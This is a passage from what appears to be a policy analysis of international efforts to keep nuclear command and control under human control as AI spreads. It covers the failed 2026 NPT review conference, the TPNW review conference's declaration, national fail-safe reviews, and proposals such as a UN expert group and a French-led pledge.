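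Another nuclear power could have supported Russia on the human-control paragraph without the public record showing it. Delegates began discussing Rev. 2 in an open meeting on Monday 18 May but did not finish the preamble. On Tuesday they moved into private session at the request of some parties, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026). The human-control paragraph was number 59, so any discussion of its last version must have been private.

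Still, it is unlikely that all five opposed the principle, because several had just repeated it in their national reports to the same conference, and withholding a promise they had already made in public would have given them little leverage. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) quotes the American report, in which the United States promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. This version omits the word "critical", which had limited the American promise of 2022. France referred to its 2022 commitment. China had accepted human control over the decision in 2024, and Rev. 2 went little further than that.

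The votes on Mexico's resolution suggest a different objection that the P3 might have had. All three voted against the resolution, saying that it neglected AI's benefits, while China abstained. That reason hardly applied to Viet's second revision (Rev. 2), which was narrower than the resolution, mentioned benefits and even welcomed the nuclear-weapon states' own statements. But the P3 had also voted against putting the subject on the Assembly's next agenda, so if they resisted anything in private, it was probably Rev. 2's call for discussions among all NPT parties "with a view to agreeing measures" on AI.

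Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to weaken the document's commitments to reduce the number and importance of nuclear weapons, but they do not include AI in that account. The best reading of the evidence is that Russia openly opposed the human-control language and that none of the other four is known to have defended it.

### Russia's own statement

Russia's objection is odd, because its national report made a similar point. According to the Arms Control Association's unofficial translation, Russia reported that people always have a "decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons, under strict oversight by its highest leaders. Su and colleagues had found no clear Russian position the previous October, so this seems to be Russia's first in writing. Any statement from the three-power dialogue promised in Shenzhen would be its first joint position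 on human control.

Russia published a policy of this kind within about six months of a General Assembly resolution urging nuclear-weapon states to do so. Despite the timing, the NPT is a more likely cause than the resolution. Russia had voted against the resolution, and the sentence in its report mentions neither the resolution nor AI. NPT parties also expect the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states to report on what they are doing, which gives those states a reason to include something reassuring.

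Russia's December 2024 comments to the UN on military AI may help explain why it described its practice in a report but refused similar words in a shared document. Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons with AI, but opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. A government that describes its own practice can decide for itself what "decisive" means, but other governments can dispute its interpretation once the same idea is in an agreed text.

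### Why other disputed passages survived

Russia's opposition does not fully explain why the paragraph disappeared, since other passages stayed in despite equally firm objections. The French delegation said it "cannot accept" any reference to the TPNW, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, but the reference stayed in the final draft. American diplomats tried to remove language supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but most of the other parties stopped them. The United States then said it would have joined a consensus on the result.

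Consensus gives each state a veto over the whole document. A delegation that dislikes one paragraph has to decide whether to block the document over it, and the president has to guess whether it would. The paragraph's supporters can influence that guess by showing how much they care about the paragraph.

There is little sign that they did so for human control. After the delegates' first reading of the zero draft, Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 5* (2026) listed the main points of dispute, including nuclear sharing, testing and Iran, and did not mention AI. Elbahtimy observes that the most active delegations care strongly about a few issues and much less about the rest. Many governments liked the human-control paragraph, but probably very few would have risked the document for it, and it had one determined opponent, so it was easy to give up. Viet was also shortening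 the document, and cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 between Rev. 2 and Rev. 3.

Non-nuclear states were also divided about risk reduction in general. Switzerland led a group that wanted detailed measures. The New Agenda Coalition, whose six members include Mexico, feared that the nuclear powers would use talk of "strategic stability" to postpone disarmament, and opposed the way the final draft framed risk reduction. Mexico therefore wanted the document to include human control, but distrusted the part on risk reduction, where it ended up.

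The remaining line on emerging technologies depended heavily on the five nuclear-weapon states talking to each other. On 21 May, the day Viet circulated Rev. 3, the P3 urged all five to begin talks on strategic stability and concrete ways to reduce risk. China's representative, Sun Xiaobo, had already told the conference that China had "no interest" in the American proposal for such talks. The meeting of Trump and Xi in Beijing on 14 May did not help the conference either. Trump told a reporter afterwards that they had discussed "denuclearization" and that the response was positive, but he could not say what Xi had committed to.

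### The dispute over Iran

The conference failed for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and again in 2026, although the sites were under international safeguards. In the zero draft, Viet mentioned both Iran's failure to comply with its safeguards agreement and the "grave concerns" that states had expressed about the attacks. He dropped the passage about the attacks in Rev. 1. In Rev. 3 he added a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

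The American delegation insisted on naming Iran, according to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball. Iran refused and objected that the text had no passage on the attacks. In the final draft, which Viet released around midnight as the last day began, the disputed paragraph was the only one still in brackets, which mark text under negotiation.

*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes the choice Viet faced that evening. He could present the draft for adoption, which would have forced either the United States or Iran to reject it in public, or announce that the parties had not agreed. He chose the second and told reporters that "no one blocked consensus". He also said that other sections had caused difficulties. Japan and South Korea were unhappy that he had deleted a paragraph on North Korea, and European states were unhappy that he had removed a reference to the occupied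 Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. He had apparently made both changes to satisfy Russia. By then, Elbahtimy writes, many of the treaty's usual supporters no longer cared much whether the conference adopted the draft.

A last-minute deal between the United States and Iran would therefore have produced an agreed document with no mention of human control. But even if Russia had accepted the paragraph in Rev. 2, the conference would have lost it the next day in a dispute over uranium enrichment and air strikes. A review conference covers reactors, inspections, regional conflicts and disarmament in one document, and a dispute about any of them can block agreement on the rest. Mexico's resolution covered a single subject, so it did not face that risk.

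### Questions for the five nuclear-weapon states

Because the conference failed, the non-nuclear states also missed out on a new procedure that might have been more useful for NC3 than the lost paragraph. In Rev. 3, Viet proposed that each review conference hold a special session on the national report of each of the five nuclear-weapon states. Other parties could send questions beforehand to the UN's disarmament office, which would circulate them. At the session, they could discuss the report in person with the government's representatives. Elbahtimy considered this the most concrete proposal in the draft and noted that the five states had been reluctant to accept anything like it.

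Three of the five nuclear-weapon states had included statements about human control in their 2026 reports, so AI would have been a natural subject for questions. Mexico could have asked the United States whether "in all cases" covers software that sorts satellite data hours before the president hears of a problem. Switzerland could have asked Russia which nuclear tasks a computer may perform without a person checking the result.

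Officials might well have cited secrecy and given evasive answers, but they would have had to do so in front of governments whose support for the treaty they want to keep. Anyone could also have compared their answers with the ones they gave at the next conference. The procedure also avoids the problem that defeated the human-control paragraph, because Russia could explain its own policy without accepting anyone else's definition.

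The final draft contained a weaker version that limited the sessions to the next review cycle, dropped the requirement for interactive discussion and moved them to a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy thinks would probably have excluded international organisations and campaign groups. Governments would still have attended, so the sessions could have been useful. Privacy might have made officials a little franker, but outsiders would have found it much harder to know what they had said.

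After Viet announced the failure, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed. Russia rejected the idea, and China called it a "selective approach" to a package. China's objection was reasonable, since governments had accepted passages they disliked in return for others they wanted, and the American proposal would have kept only one part of that bargain. The objection also suited China, which would have faced questions about its growing arsenal. Viet concluded that there was no consensus on the proposal either.

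The American proposal is some evidence against the view that the United States avoids large forums, since the sessions would have let other NPT parties discuss American nuclear policy. The United States may have considered the NPT a more suitable place for this than the UN, or may have just wanted some result from the conference in New York. The nuclear-weapon states can still voluntarily submit reports and answer questions, but the next preparatory meeting is in 2028 and the next review conference is in 2031.

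### The value and cost of consensus

NPT parties go to such trouble over an agreed text because it still matters years later. At the 2000 conference, the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. They have not done so, and all five are modernising their forces. In 2026, diplomats were still arguing about whether the new document should reaffirm that promise or merely recall it. The nuclear powers preferred "recall", the weaker verb, which suggests they thought the 2000 promise still had force.

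An agreed sentence on human control would have had similar standing. The P3 and Russia can dismiss Mexico's resolution because they voted against it, but they could not have dismissed a document they had accepted on those grounds. Even the narrow wording of Rev. 2 would have been the first joint commitment on the subject to include Russia, though it would not have bound the four nuclear-armed states outside the P5.

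The drawback is that a single government can prevent all this, and Iran's part in the outcome shows that it need not be a nuclear power. Although a consensus rule should in theory make objectors identify themselves, in New York they could make most of their final objections in private, and because Viet decided not to present the draft, no one had to reject it formally. Observers are still unsure who wanted the human-control paragraph removed, whereas anyone can look up who opposed Mexico's resolution.

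## The nuclear ban treaty, which the nuclear powers boycott

The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) met at the UN's New York headquarters from 30 November to 4 December 2026, six months after the NPT conference failed. The treaty bars its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The conference called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. Delegates agreed on this by consensus, which was much easier because no nuclear-armed state attended.

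### How the treaty came about

Frustration with slow disarmament under the NPT was a major reason for the ban treaty, according to BASIC's *Envisioning Future Pathways for the Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* (2026). Another was growing attention to the harm nuclear weapons do to people. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014, where scientists and relief organisations explained that no country or agency could care adequately for the victims of a nuclear explosion. Delegates also discussed accidental launches and the risk of hackers breaking into command systems. In a paper for the treaty's first meeting, the TPNW President-designate (2022) called knowledge of these effects and risks "a key motivation" for the treaty.

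The P5 stayed away from the first two conferences, arguing that they would distract from practical steps towards disarmament. The United Kingdom and the United States attended the third, but opposed the ban that many other governments then began to demand. In October 2016 the First Committee voted to start negotiations. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour. Nine years later, each of these states except North Korea voted on Mexico's resolution on AI in NC3 as it had in 2016. Their positions on that resolution may therefore reflect an old dispute about who should make nuclear rules as much as their views on AI.

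In July 2017, 122 countries agreed on the text of the treaty (Lewis and Mian, 2025, *The Scientific Advisory Group for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). The treaty entered into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member that did, and it voted against the treaty.

On the day the treaty was adopted, the P3 said that it disregarded the realities of international security and that they would never join. They credited nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. In October 2018 all five nuclear-weapon states jointly rejected the treaty and denied that it contributed to customary international law, the unwritten rules that can bind states without their signature. They have issued few joint positions since 2016, so this is a rare case of a broad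 forum prompting them to act together, though only to oppose the treaty.

A nuclear-armed state could join, but it would have to take its weapons out of service immediately and destroy them within ten years, the deadline the parties have set. A country that hosts an ally's weapons would have to ensure their "prompt removal", according to the treaty text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The treaty has no rules on command systems, because its members would have no usable weapons to command. So when the parties ask for human control, they are addressing only countries outside the treaty.

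### The 2026 declaration on AI

The review conference was attended by the treaty's 75 parties, 26 countries that have signed but not ratified it, and 46 observers (Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*, 2026). The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

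In the declaration, the parties warned that AI and other new technologies "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons" if states use them to command their forces or for early warning of an attack. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons or, in Jiji Press's Japanese account, of their nuclear forces. Either wording sounds broader than the Biden–Xi sentence, which also left out early warning.

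News accounts of the declaration mention no definition of human control and no request for reports or talks. The parties seem to have roughly repeated what the General Assembly had demanded a year earlier, with support from fewer governments. Some of the same sponsors were active in both forums. Austria and Mexico co-hosted a side event in New York on AI in nuclear command with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), according to ICAN's website.

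The request for human control is in tension with the treaty's purpose. ICAN's executive director, Melissa Parke, told the opening session that there was "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability", as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports. Four days later the parties asked for human control, which is a form of responsible management. Their request is less likely than the American clause of 2023 to seem to legitimise nuclear weapons, because they also declared that ending reliance on the weapons was "imperative" and called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" (quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*).

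This makes the text safer for supporters of abolition but less likely to persuade anyone else. The parties promised more dialogue with states outside the treaty, including nuclear-armed ones. But the document calls deterrence a fallacy, so a French or Russian official who believes that deterrence prevents war is unlikely to take its advice on warning software.

Libby Flatoff of the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament, urged the parties to demand that the P5 start technical talks on reducing the risks of AI in nuclear and dual-use military systems, and report regularly on their progress (Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026)). The P5 could refuse this too, but outsiders would at least know whether the talks had taken place.

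### The missing allies

Nobody expected the nuclear-armed states to attend the 2026 conference, and the absence of their allies may matter more. Belgium, Germany and Norway observed the parties' 2023 meeting, according to Japan Today's *Nuclear arms ban treaty confab warns of 'existential threat to humanity'*. No NATO member did so in 2026. Belgium and Germany host American nuclear bombs, and all three countries can discuss nuclear policy privately with the United States through NATO, so they could have taken the parties' concerns about AI into a smaller forum.

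At the 2023 meeting, the parties removed an explicit reference to hosting another country's nuclear weapons from their draft declaration and instead expressed regret about "extended nuclear security guarantees". They may have done so partly as a modest concession to the NATO observers, but those countries later stopped attending anyway.

Japan again declined to observe, although survivors of the atomic bombings and the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki attended. In 2023 its government had said it was staying away because the nuclear-armed states were absent, which made Japan's participation depend on the decisions of those nine states. Australia took a different view, as it had when it voted for Mexico's resolution. Akira Kawasaki, a Japanese campaigner, reported in a newsletter just before the conference that the deputy speaker of Australia's lower house would observe.

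### What the treaty's scientists have done

In 2022 the parties created a Scientific Advisory Group, which now has 15 members. Governments nominate them, but they serve as individuals. Its co-chairs, Lewis and Mian, list specialisms that include nuclear engineering, verification, meteorology and public health, but not computing.

The TPNW Scientific Advisory Group has paid little attention to AI. Its review of nuclear risks for the parties' 2025 meeting, *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025), gave AI one short paragraph, in which the group welcomed the Biden–Xi statement and wrote that it "could prevent some new nuclear risks". The review did not discuss AI in early warning or in advice to leaders. *Key Findings and Recommendations from the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group* (Mian and Kütt, 2025), a summary by two of the group's members, does not mention AI, though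 Mian and Kütt said the group would report again to the 2026 review conference.

The group gave more space to a related danger, that an adversary will mistake a military exercise for preparations to attack. It suggested that the parties commission research on this danger and consider calling for a moratorium on nuclear exercises during crises. Such exercises can produce ambiguous data that a warning system, with or without AI, has to interpret.

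The group's most successful idea was a new UN study of the effects of nuclear war, which it recommended in 2023. Ireland and New Zealand, both parties to the treaty, took the proposal to the General Assembly the next year, which led to the UN panel now studying those effects, including famine. Their resolution had 48 sponsors, including Norway and Switzerland, which have not joined the treaty. In April 2026 the panel consulted governments and experts during the NPT review conference, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026).

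This is probably the best-documented case of the TPNW changing what another forum did. Researchers had proposed such a study about ten years earlier, but the treaty provided an official body to recommend it and a group of governments ready to sponsor it. The parties could do something similar for AI by asking the body's scientists for a report on how warning-centre staff respond to false outputs. The scientists could not inspect any real command system, but they could use public research on automation bias.

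### Stigma and investment

Supporters of the treaty hope it will make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical and biological ones, even in countries that never join. The Arms Control Association credits it with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing.

Events in 2022 are some evidence for this. In June the treaty's parties condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". In November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners see the treaty's influence in that wording, but a simpler explanation is that Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine had alarmed many governments that had nothing to do with the treaty. The declaration did not noticeably restrain Russia, which lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons two years later.

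The treaty may have influenced some investors. In January 2018, six months after its adoption, the Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including internationally. If the treaty did influence ABP, it did so in a country whose government had voted against it. But Norway's state investment fund had excluded several such companies by early 2006, more than a decade before the treaty existed. Divestment also has a limited effect on this industry because governments will keep buying missiles whoever owns the shares.

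None of this has reduced the arsenals. The TPNW's Scientific Advisory Group reported that the estimated number of warheads rose from 12,120 to about 12,300 in the year to early 2025, and that all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their forces. The Arms Control Association told the conference that the treaty "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states".

The nuclear powers are right that the treaty does not bind them. Their security argument also has some merit, because a country that disarmed while its rival did not would take a serious risk, and the treaty's parties have little to offer it in return. But the P5's preferred alternative, gradual disarmament as conditions allow, has also done badly, as the expiry of New START showed.

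### Help for people harmed by nuclear tests

The parties have made more progress on helping test victims. The treaty requires them to help affected people and clean up contaminated places in their own territory, and to support other members in doing so. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons for 40 years, has about 8,400 square kilometres of land that needs treatment under its laws. Britain and the United States exploded 33 nuclear devices in Kiribati, a Pacific island state, and nobody has comprehensively studied the health effects.

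At the review conference the parties agreed to a UN-managed programme to match affected communities with offers of money from governments and others. They postponed a trust fund, which Kazakhstan's deputy foreign minister had brought up in March 2025 (The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025)), and set up a committee to work on it. The parties next meet in November 2028. Brown (2026), in *Defining Success at the First Review Conference*, had urged them to measure results instead of compliance with procedures. By that standard the programme will have achieved nothing until someone funds a project. The parties can survey soil, treat patients and raise money without permission from the countries that did the testing, but they have no equivalent way to work on another state's warning software.

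Parke also claimed an effect on two nuclear powers. At a press conference on the final day, Parke said that Britain had opened an inquiry the week before into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and that France had expanded its law on recognition and compensation for test victims that same week. Parke argued that help for victims was known to be a key issue for the conference. ICAN's website describes the French step as a vote in the National Assembly, which may not be the last stage in changing a law.

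Both countries had their own reasons to act, although the timing is suggestive. France passed its compensation law in 2010, seven years before the treaty. In June 2025 a French parliamentary inquiry into the tests in Polynesia recommended making compensation easier to get. British veterans had campaigned for decades, and the government announced a medal for them in 2022. Governments also need months to prepare an inquiry or a bill, so the conference is more likely to have affected when a decision was announced than the decision itself.

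| Evidence | Would support Parke | Would count against Parke |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Ministers moved the announcement or vote forward to come before the conference | Ministers or parliament had fixed the date earlier for other reasons |
| Internal papers | Officials mentioned the conference when advising ministers | Officials discussed only veterans, court cases and voters |
| Parliamentary debates | Supporters of the changes cited the treaty | Nobody mentioned it |
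| Earlier treaty meetings | Britain or France took similar steps around the meetings of 2022, 2023 and 2025 | Their earlier steps came at unrelated times |

In 2025 Britain and France voted against the UN General Assembly resolution on helping victims of nuclear use and testing, which is a reason to doubt that the treaty is driving their policy. Britain has also said that Kiribati, a party to the treaty, needs no further clean-up. If the treaty were driving British policy, one would expect Britain to change its position on Kiribati, and not only on its own veterans.

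The treaty may have influenced Britain and France indirectly, by giving campaigners there publicity, expert contacts and a regular occasion to press their governments. This is plausible, and interviews with the officials and legislators involved could test it. But Britain and France have elections, a free press and organised campaigners, and they have already promised human control over more than the launch decision. Such pressure would have much less effect in Russia or China, where a broader commitment on NC3 would be new.

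## Proposals for connecting the two kinds of forum

No procedure connects the ban treaty's meetings with the talks among nuclear powers, so campaigners in Britain and France have to take the treaty's ideas to their own governments. The same gap exists for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where the General Assembly can urge governments to publish their policies and the P5 can meet afterwards without mentioning the request. Several organisations and governments have proposed ways to link the two kinds of forum.

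### A P5 declaration that other states join later

The most ambitious plan is the *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. The institute wrote it with the Strategic Foresight Group after the last of their expert meetings on the P5. Under the plan, the five governments would jointly declare that humans keep responsibility for nuclear decisions, and the declaration would also cover the systems that advise leaders and carry messages. It would follow up on their January 2022 statement that a nuclear war must never be fought.

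Officials in the P5 process could put AI on their agenda and work towards a text, or the five leaders could issue a short statement and then tell their officials to fill in the details. Experience suggests starting with the leaders is better. Biden and Xi agreed on their sentence six months after their officials' first talks on AI, while P5 officials took about four years to write a glossary.

The UN Security Council could then endorse the declaration, which would give its ten elected members a vote on the text. After that, the P5 would extend the framework to the other nuclear-armed states and eventually turn it into a global agreement. They might also create an agency to recommend standards and common tests, and admit more countries over time. If governments disliked the idea of an agency, it could begin with joint training.

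The two organisations acknowledge ten obstacles, including secrecy, mistrust and governments' temptation to deny the risks when they want public support for AI spending. They also accept that algorithms are much harder to inspect than missiles. They would therefore leave openness between governments for the distant future and start by requiring that a system's own operators can understand its output.

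The order of the steps is a bigger problem, because no other step can begin until all five governments agree. A Russian refusal would therefore also hold up India and Pakistan, although both have publicly accepted some form of human control. The P5 could avoid this by opening the leaders' statement for signature on the day they issue it, but they might not want to give states outside the NPT equal standing. Non-nuclear states would come last, and would probably have as little influence on the wording as they had on the 1963 test ban.

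The plan looks a little more realistic now than when it appeared in February 2025, because Russia has since described its own practice to the 2026 NPT review. The word "responsibility" might also help, though partly because it sets a weak standard. A president is responsible for a launch even if they never questioned the software's advice.

### SIPRI's routes from principle to practice

Su and colleagues think a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons is unrealistic while the nuclear powers trust each other so little. They propose developing ideas in existing forums that both nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states attend, such as the REAIM summits and the working groups of Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an informal initiative that the United States started in 2019. Promising ideas could then go to the P5 or, eventually, to a new UN body. In the meantime, a UN study could ask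 governments which risks worry them most, and each nuclear-armed state could publish its plans for AI in its nuclear forces.

This plan has the advantage that no single government can stop all of it. But it relies on somebody taking an idea from one forum to the next, which no government has to do. REAIM has since become a less promising place to start, because the summit in A Coruña dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons four months after SIPRI published the plan.

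Su and colleagues also suggest starting with an easily achievable goal, such as an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. No state seems to operate one yet, but a ban may not be easy to achieve. It would require Russia to give up Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone it has reportedly been developing. An American delegate told the First Committee in November 2025 that Russia had tested the drone during that session, according to UN Transcripts. Su and colleagues add that the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise evade it by calling a drone conventional.

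Rules about behaviour may be more practical. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their ships and aircraft should act when they met at sea. China, France, Russia and the United States have all joined a voluntary 2014 code for similar encounters in the western Pacific. Rivals could draw up comparable rules for underwater drones that come close to missile submarines, and other navies could adopt them. A captain can see whether another ship obeys such a rule, although less easily under water, whereas nobody can watch a foreign warning centre in this way.

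### National fail-safe reviews

A government can review its own warning centre without waiting for others. In February 2026, five networks of former officials and security experts called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, and suggested internal "fail-safe" reviews as one way to do so (Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use*, 2026). The signatories include a former Pakistani army chief, Jehangir Karamat, and a former commander of India's nuclear forces, Amit Sharma, but the only one listed under Russia is an independent researcher.

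A fail-safe system remains safe when part of it breaks. In *Guarding the unthinkable*, Berghofer (2025) traces one of the term's first nuclear uses to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. Bombers could take off during an alert but would continue to their targets only if they received a specific order, so they would turn back if the radio failed.

The United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of such safeguards. An independent commission conducted the first between 1990 and 1992, and the Navy later added coded locks to its submarines' missiles. The second, which Congress ordered in December 2021, ended in 2024, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. The reviewers came from outside the nuclear forces but had access to classified information. By October 2025, Berghofer writes, the Trump administration had said nothing in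 public about the second review or its plans for the findings.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025), summarising a workshop with British officials, says a review can cover nuclear policy, procedures, command systems and weapon design. For AI, reviewers could trace every path by which a model's output reaches the leader's advisers, which no foreign inspector would have enough access to do.

The five networks stress that reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification. They also asked the P5 to support fail-safe measures in a joint statement at the 2026 NPT review, which the P5 apparently did not do. But the networks did not ask governments to publish anything. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) reports that participants at a workshop in India discussed sharing results as entirely up to each state. According to a Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026) summary, Chinese and other participants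 agreed that states need not share them.

Secrecy makes a review easier to accept but limits its value to other countries. Pakistani participants said that only bilateral or multilateral steps could make fail-safe measures credible, according to another Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) summary. They have a point, because a Pakistani review cannot reassure India if India never hears about it. Still, a secret review can prevent an accident, and the locks on American submarine missiles would have been worth having even if no other country had known about them.

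Berghofer wants governments to say more about their safeguards, citing France as an example. French law publicly describes how the state separates the people who carry out nuclear orders from those who provide security, and the government reports to parliament on the system. Berghofer suggests that France and Britain describe their safeguards in papers for the NPT review, separately or together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026) reports that British officials were cautiously interested in more openness but opposed an independent review on the American model. They said Britain already reviews its system continuously and the United States checks the British system every year.

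A published summary could include the reviewers' names, the functions they examined, whether they considered AI, the number of recommendations, and how many the government had carried out. It would not have to describe any weaknesses. A government could still publish a reassuring summary of a poor review, but if it reported 20 recommendations and had acted on only three of them five years later, its parliament and other states would have reason to ask why.

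### An expert group at the United Nations

The General Assembly recently created a body that could serve as a model for studying AI in NC3. On a proposal by Brazil and Norway, UN members voted by 170 to 2, with 2 abstentions, for a group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The text reprinted by King's College London explains how it will work:

- Governments nominate experts, and the secretary-general chooses among them. The members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their states.
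- The group meets in Geneva and Vienna for four two-week sessions between January 2027 and September 2029.
- It tries to agree on a report, but any member who disagrees can add a separate view.
- The Assembly then considers whether to extend its work.

Nobody has a veto over the verification group's report, and an American or Russian scientist could serve in the group even though both governments opposed it. The group is not permanent, however, and a group on AI would probably need to be, because the software changes so quickly. The Assembly approved the verification group in 2025 and will receive its report in 2029. On the same timetable, an AI group approved in 2027 would report in 2031 on systems that engineers had long since replaced. Short annual reports would be more useful.

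Egypt asked for an urgent scientific discussion of AI in nuclear weapons when it explained its vote for Mexico's resolution, and Su and colleagues mention a UN group of governmental experts as a possible later step. Neither set out a detailed design. Such a group could usefully build a mock warning centre with invented radar data. Officers would work with software that sometimes raised false alarms, and the experts would measure how often the officers recognised an alarm as false. If the group published its method, a nuclear-armed state could run the same test on its real system and keep the results secret.

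The weakness of this idea is that the experts would never see the real systems. The verification group will study warheads, containers and buildings, which inspectors can count or measure, and Brazil said the group builds on more than a decade of exchanges (UN Transcripts). Experts on NC3 would have to guess how closely their mock centre resembled a real one. A test that anyone can repeat in private partly solves this problem, but only for governments that want to know the result.

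Cost and politics would also be obstacles. The United States voted against the verification group because of its cost, even though Brazil and Norway had delayed the first meeting until 2027 to avoid adding to the UN's 2026 budget. It also voted against the resolution that set up a three-day meeting on military AI. Egypt voted for the verification group but warned that nuclear powers might use technical discussions as another excuse to delay disarmament. An AI group would face the same suspicion, perhaps with more reason, because it would study how to run nuclear forces more safely.

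### What Mexico, Japan and Switzerland could contribute

Mexico, Japan and Switzerland all talk to nuclear-armed states and to supporters of disarmament, but they have different strengths. Mexico put the subject on the UN's agenda and is still promoting it. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, described the initiative as ensuring that AI never decides to use weapons of mass destruction, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). This is much narrower than Mexico's own resolution, which demanded human control over whole NC3 systems, though Velasco may only have been simplifying for reporters. If Mexico would accept the narrow version as a first step, it could offer China and India a commitment they have already made.

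Japan has proposed a way for other states to question the nuclear powers. In 2025, its annual disarmament resolution called on the nuclear-weapon states to explain their national reports openly at NPT meetings and discuss them with non-nuclear states and civil society. Viet's draft of May 2026 proposed similar sessions. The General Assembly adopted Japan's resolution by 147 votes to 5, with 26 abstentions. The United States abstained but praised much of the text. None of the 27 original sponsors listed in the United Nations' *Steps to building a common roadmap towards a world without nuclear weapons* (2025) was a nuclear-armed state.

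Japan is better placed to persuade Washington than Beijing or Moscow. China and Russia voted against Japan's 2026 resolution, which the First Committee approved by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions, according to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. The 2025 text criticised the rapid and secretive growth of some nuclear forces, obviously referring to China. Switzerland abstained on the paragraph about questioning reports, partly because it singled out some nuclear powers and partly because it fell short of the standard of openness Switzerland wanted. Japan could probably win Swiss support by applying the paragraph equally to all five NPT nuclear-weapon states.

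Switzerland, which criticized Mexico's resolution as too vague about human control, could contribute most by drafting a short list of NC3 functions and specifying what a person must do in each. Swiss diplomats would also have a place to discuss the list, since the P5 expert meetings took place in Geneva with occasional funding from the Swiss foreign ministry.

### Following one pledge through three forums

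France would be a convenient first country to adopt the pledge in Mexico's resolution that AI will not, on its own, start a decision to use nuclear weapons. It has chaired the P5 process since September 2026 and already describes part of its nuclear system in public law.

The French government would first have to decide what "start" means. Suppose a program classifies a radar track as a missile attack and automatically calls the president's advisers to an emergency meeting. On a strict reading, AI has started the decision, because nobody would otherwise have met. On a loose reading, it has only alerted the people who will decide. France could choose the strict reading and require an officer to check the alarm against an independent source before anyone calls the meeting. This would add a few minutes, but France could accept the delay because it relies mainly on submarines that should survive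 an attack.

France would then propose the sentence to the other four. China could prefer the loose reading because it depends more on mobile land-based launchers, which an attack might destroy. The pledge avoids Russia's objection to the term "human control" by stating only what is forbidden, as Gromyko wanted for the NPT. The five would still have to define AI, unless they replaced the term with "any automated system". They could put an agreed meaning of "start" in their glossary or, if they could not agree, each publish its own reading next to the common sentence. Either would be better than the silence over American weapons in allied countries that made the NPT possible, because other states would know what each government had promised.

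Each government would next explain in its national report how it applies the pledge, beginning with the NPT preparatory meeting of 2028. Governments could take questions on their reports even though the 2026 conference failed to adopt a procedure for doing so. France and Britain held events to discuss their draft reports in 2025, although the other three did not. Switzerland might ask whether an officer has to confirm every alarm, and Mexico might ask whether the pledge covers older software without machine learning. India and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, could make the same pledge and take questions in the First Committee.

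| Step | What outsiders could check | What would stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| French doctrine | The wording, its legal force, and which body ministers say enforces it | The software, the alarm settings and the independent source |
| P5 text | Whether all five accepted the same sentence and whether their national doctrines match it | The negotiations, and any examples the five showed each other |
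| Reports and questions | Whether answers agree with earlier ones, with published law and with any summary of a fail-safe review | The reviewers' detailed findings, false alarms and test results |

No other state could confirm at any step that the warning software obeys the rule. Saltini makes this point about all such promises, writing that even if the P5 declared that humans have the final say, there would be "no simple way to verify this". The P5 might privately work through a hypothetical alarm together, which would show how officials interpret the rule but not how their computers behave.

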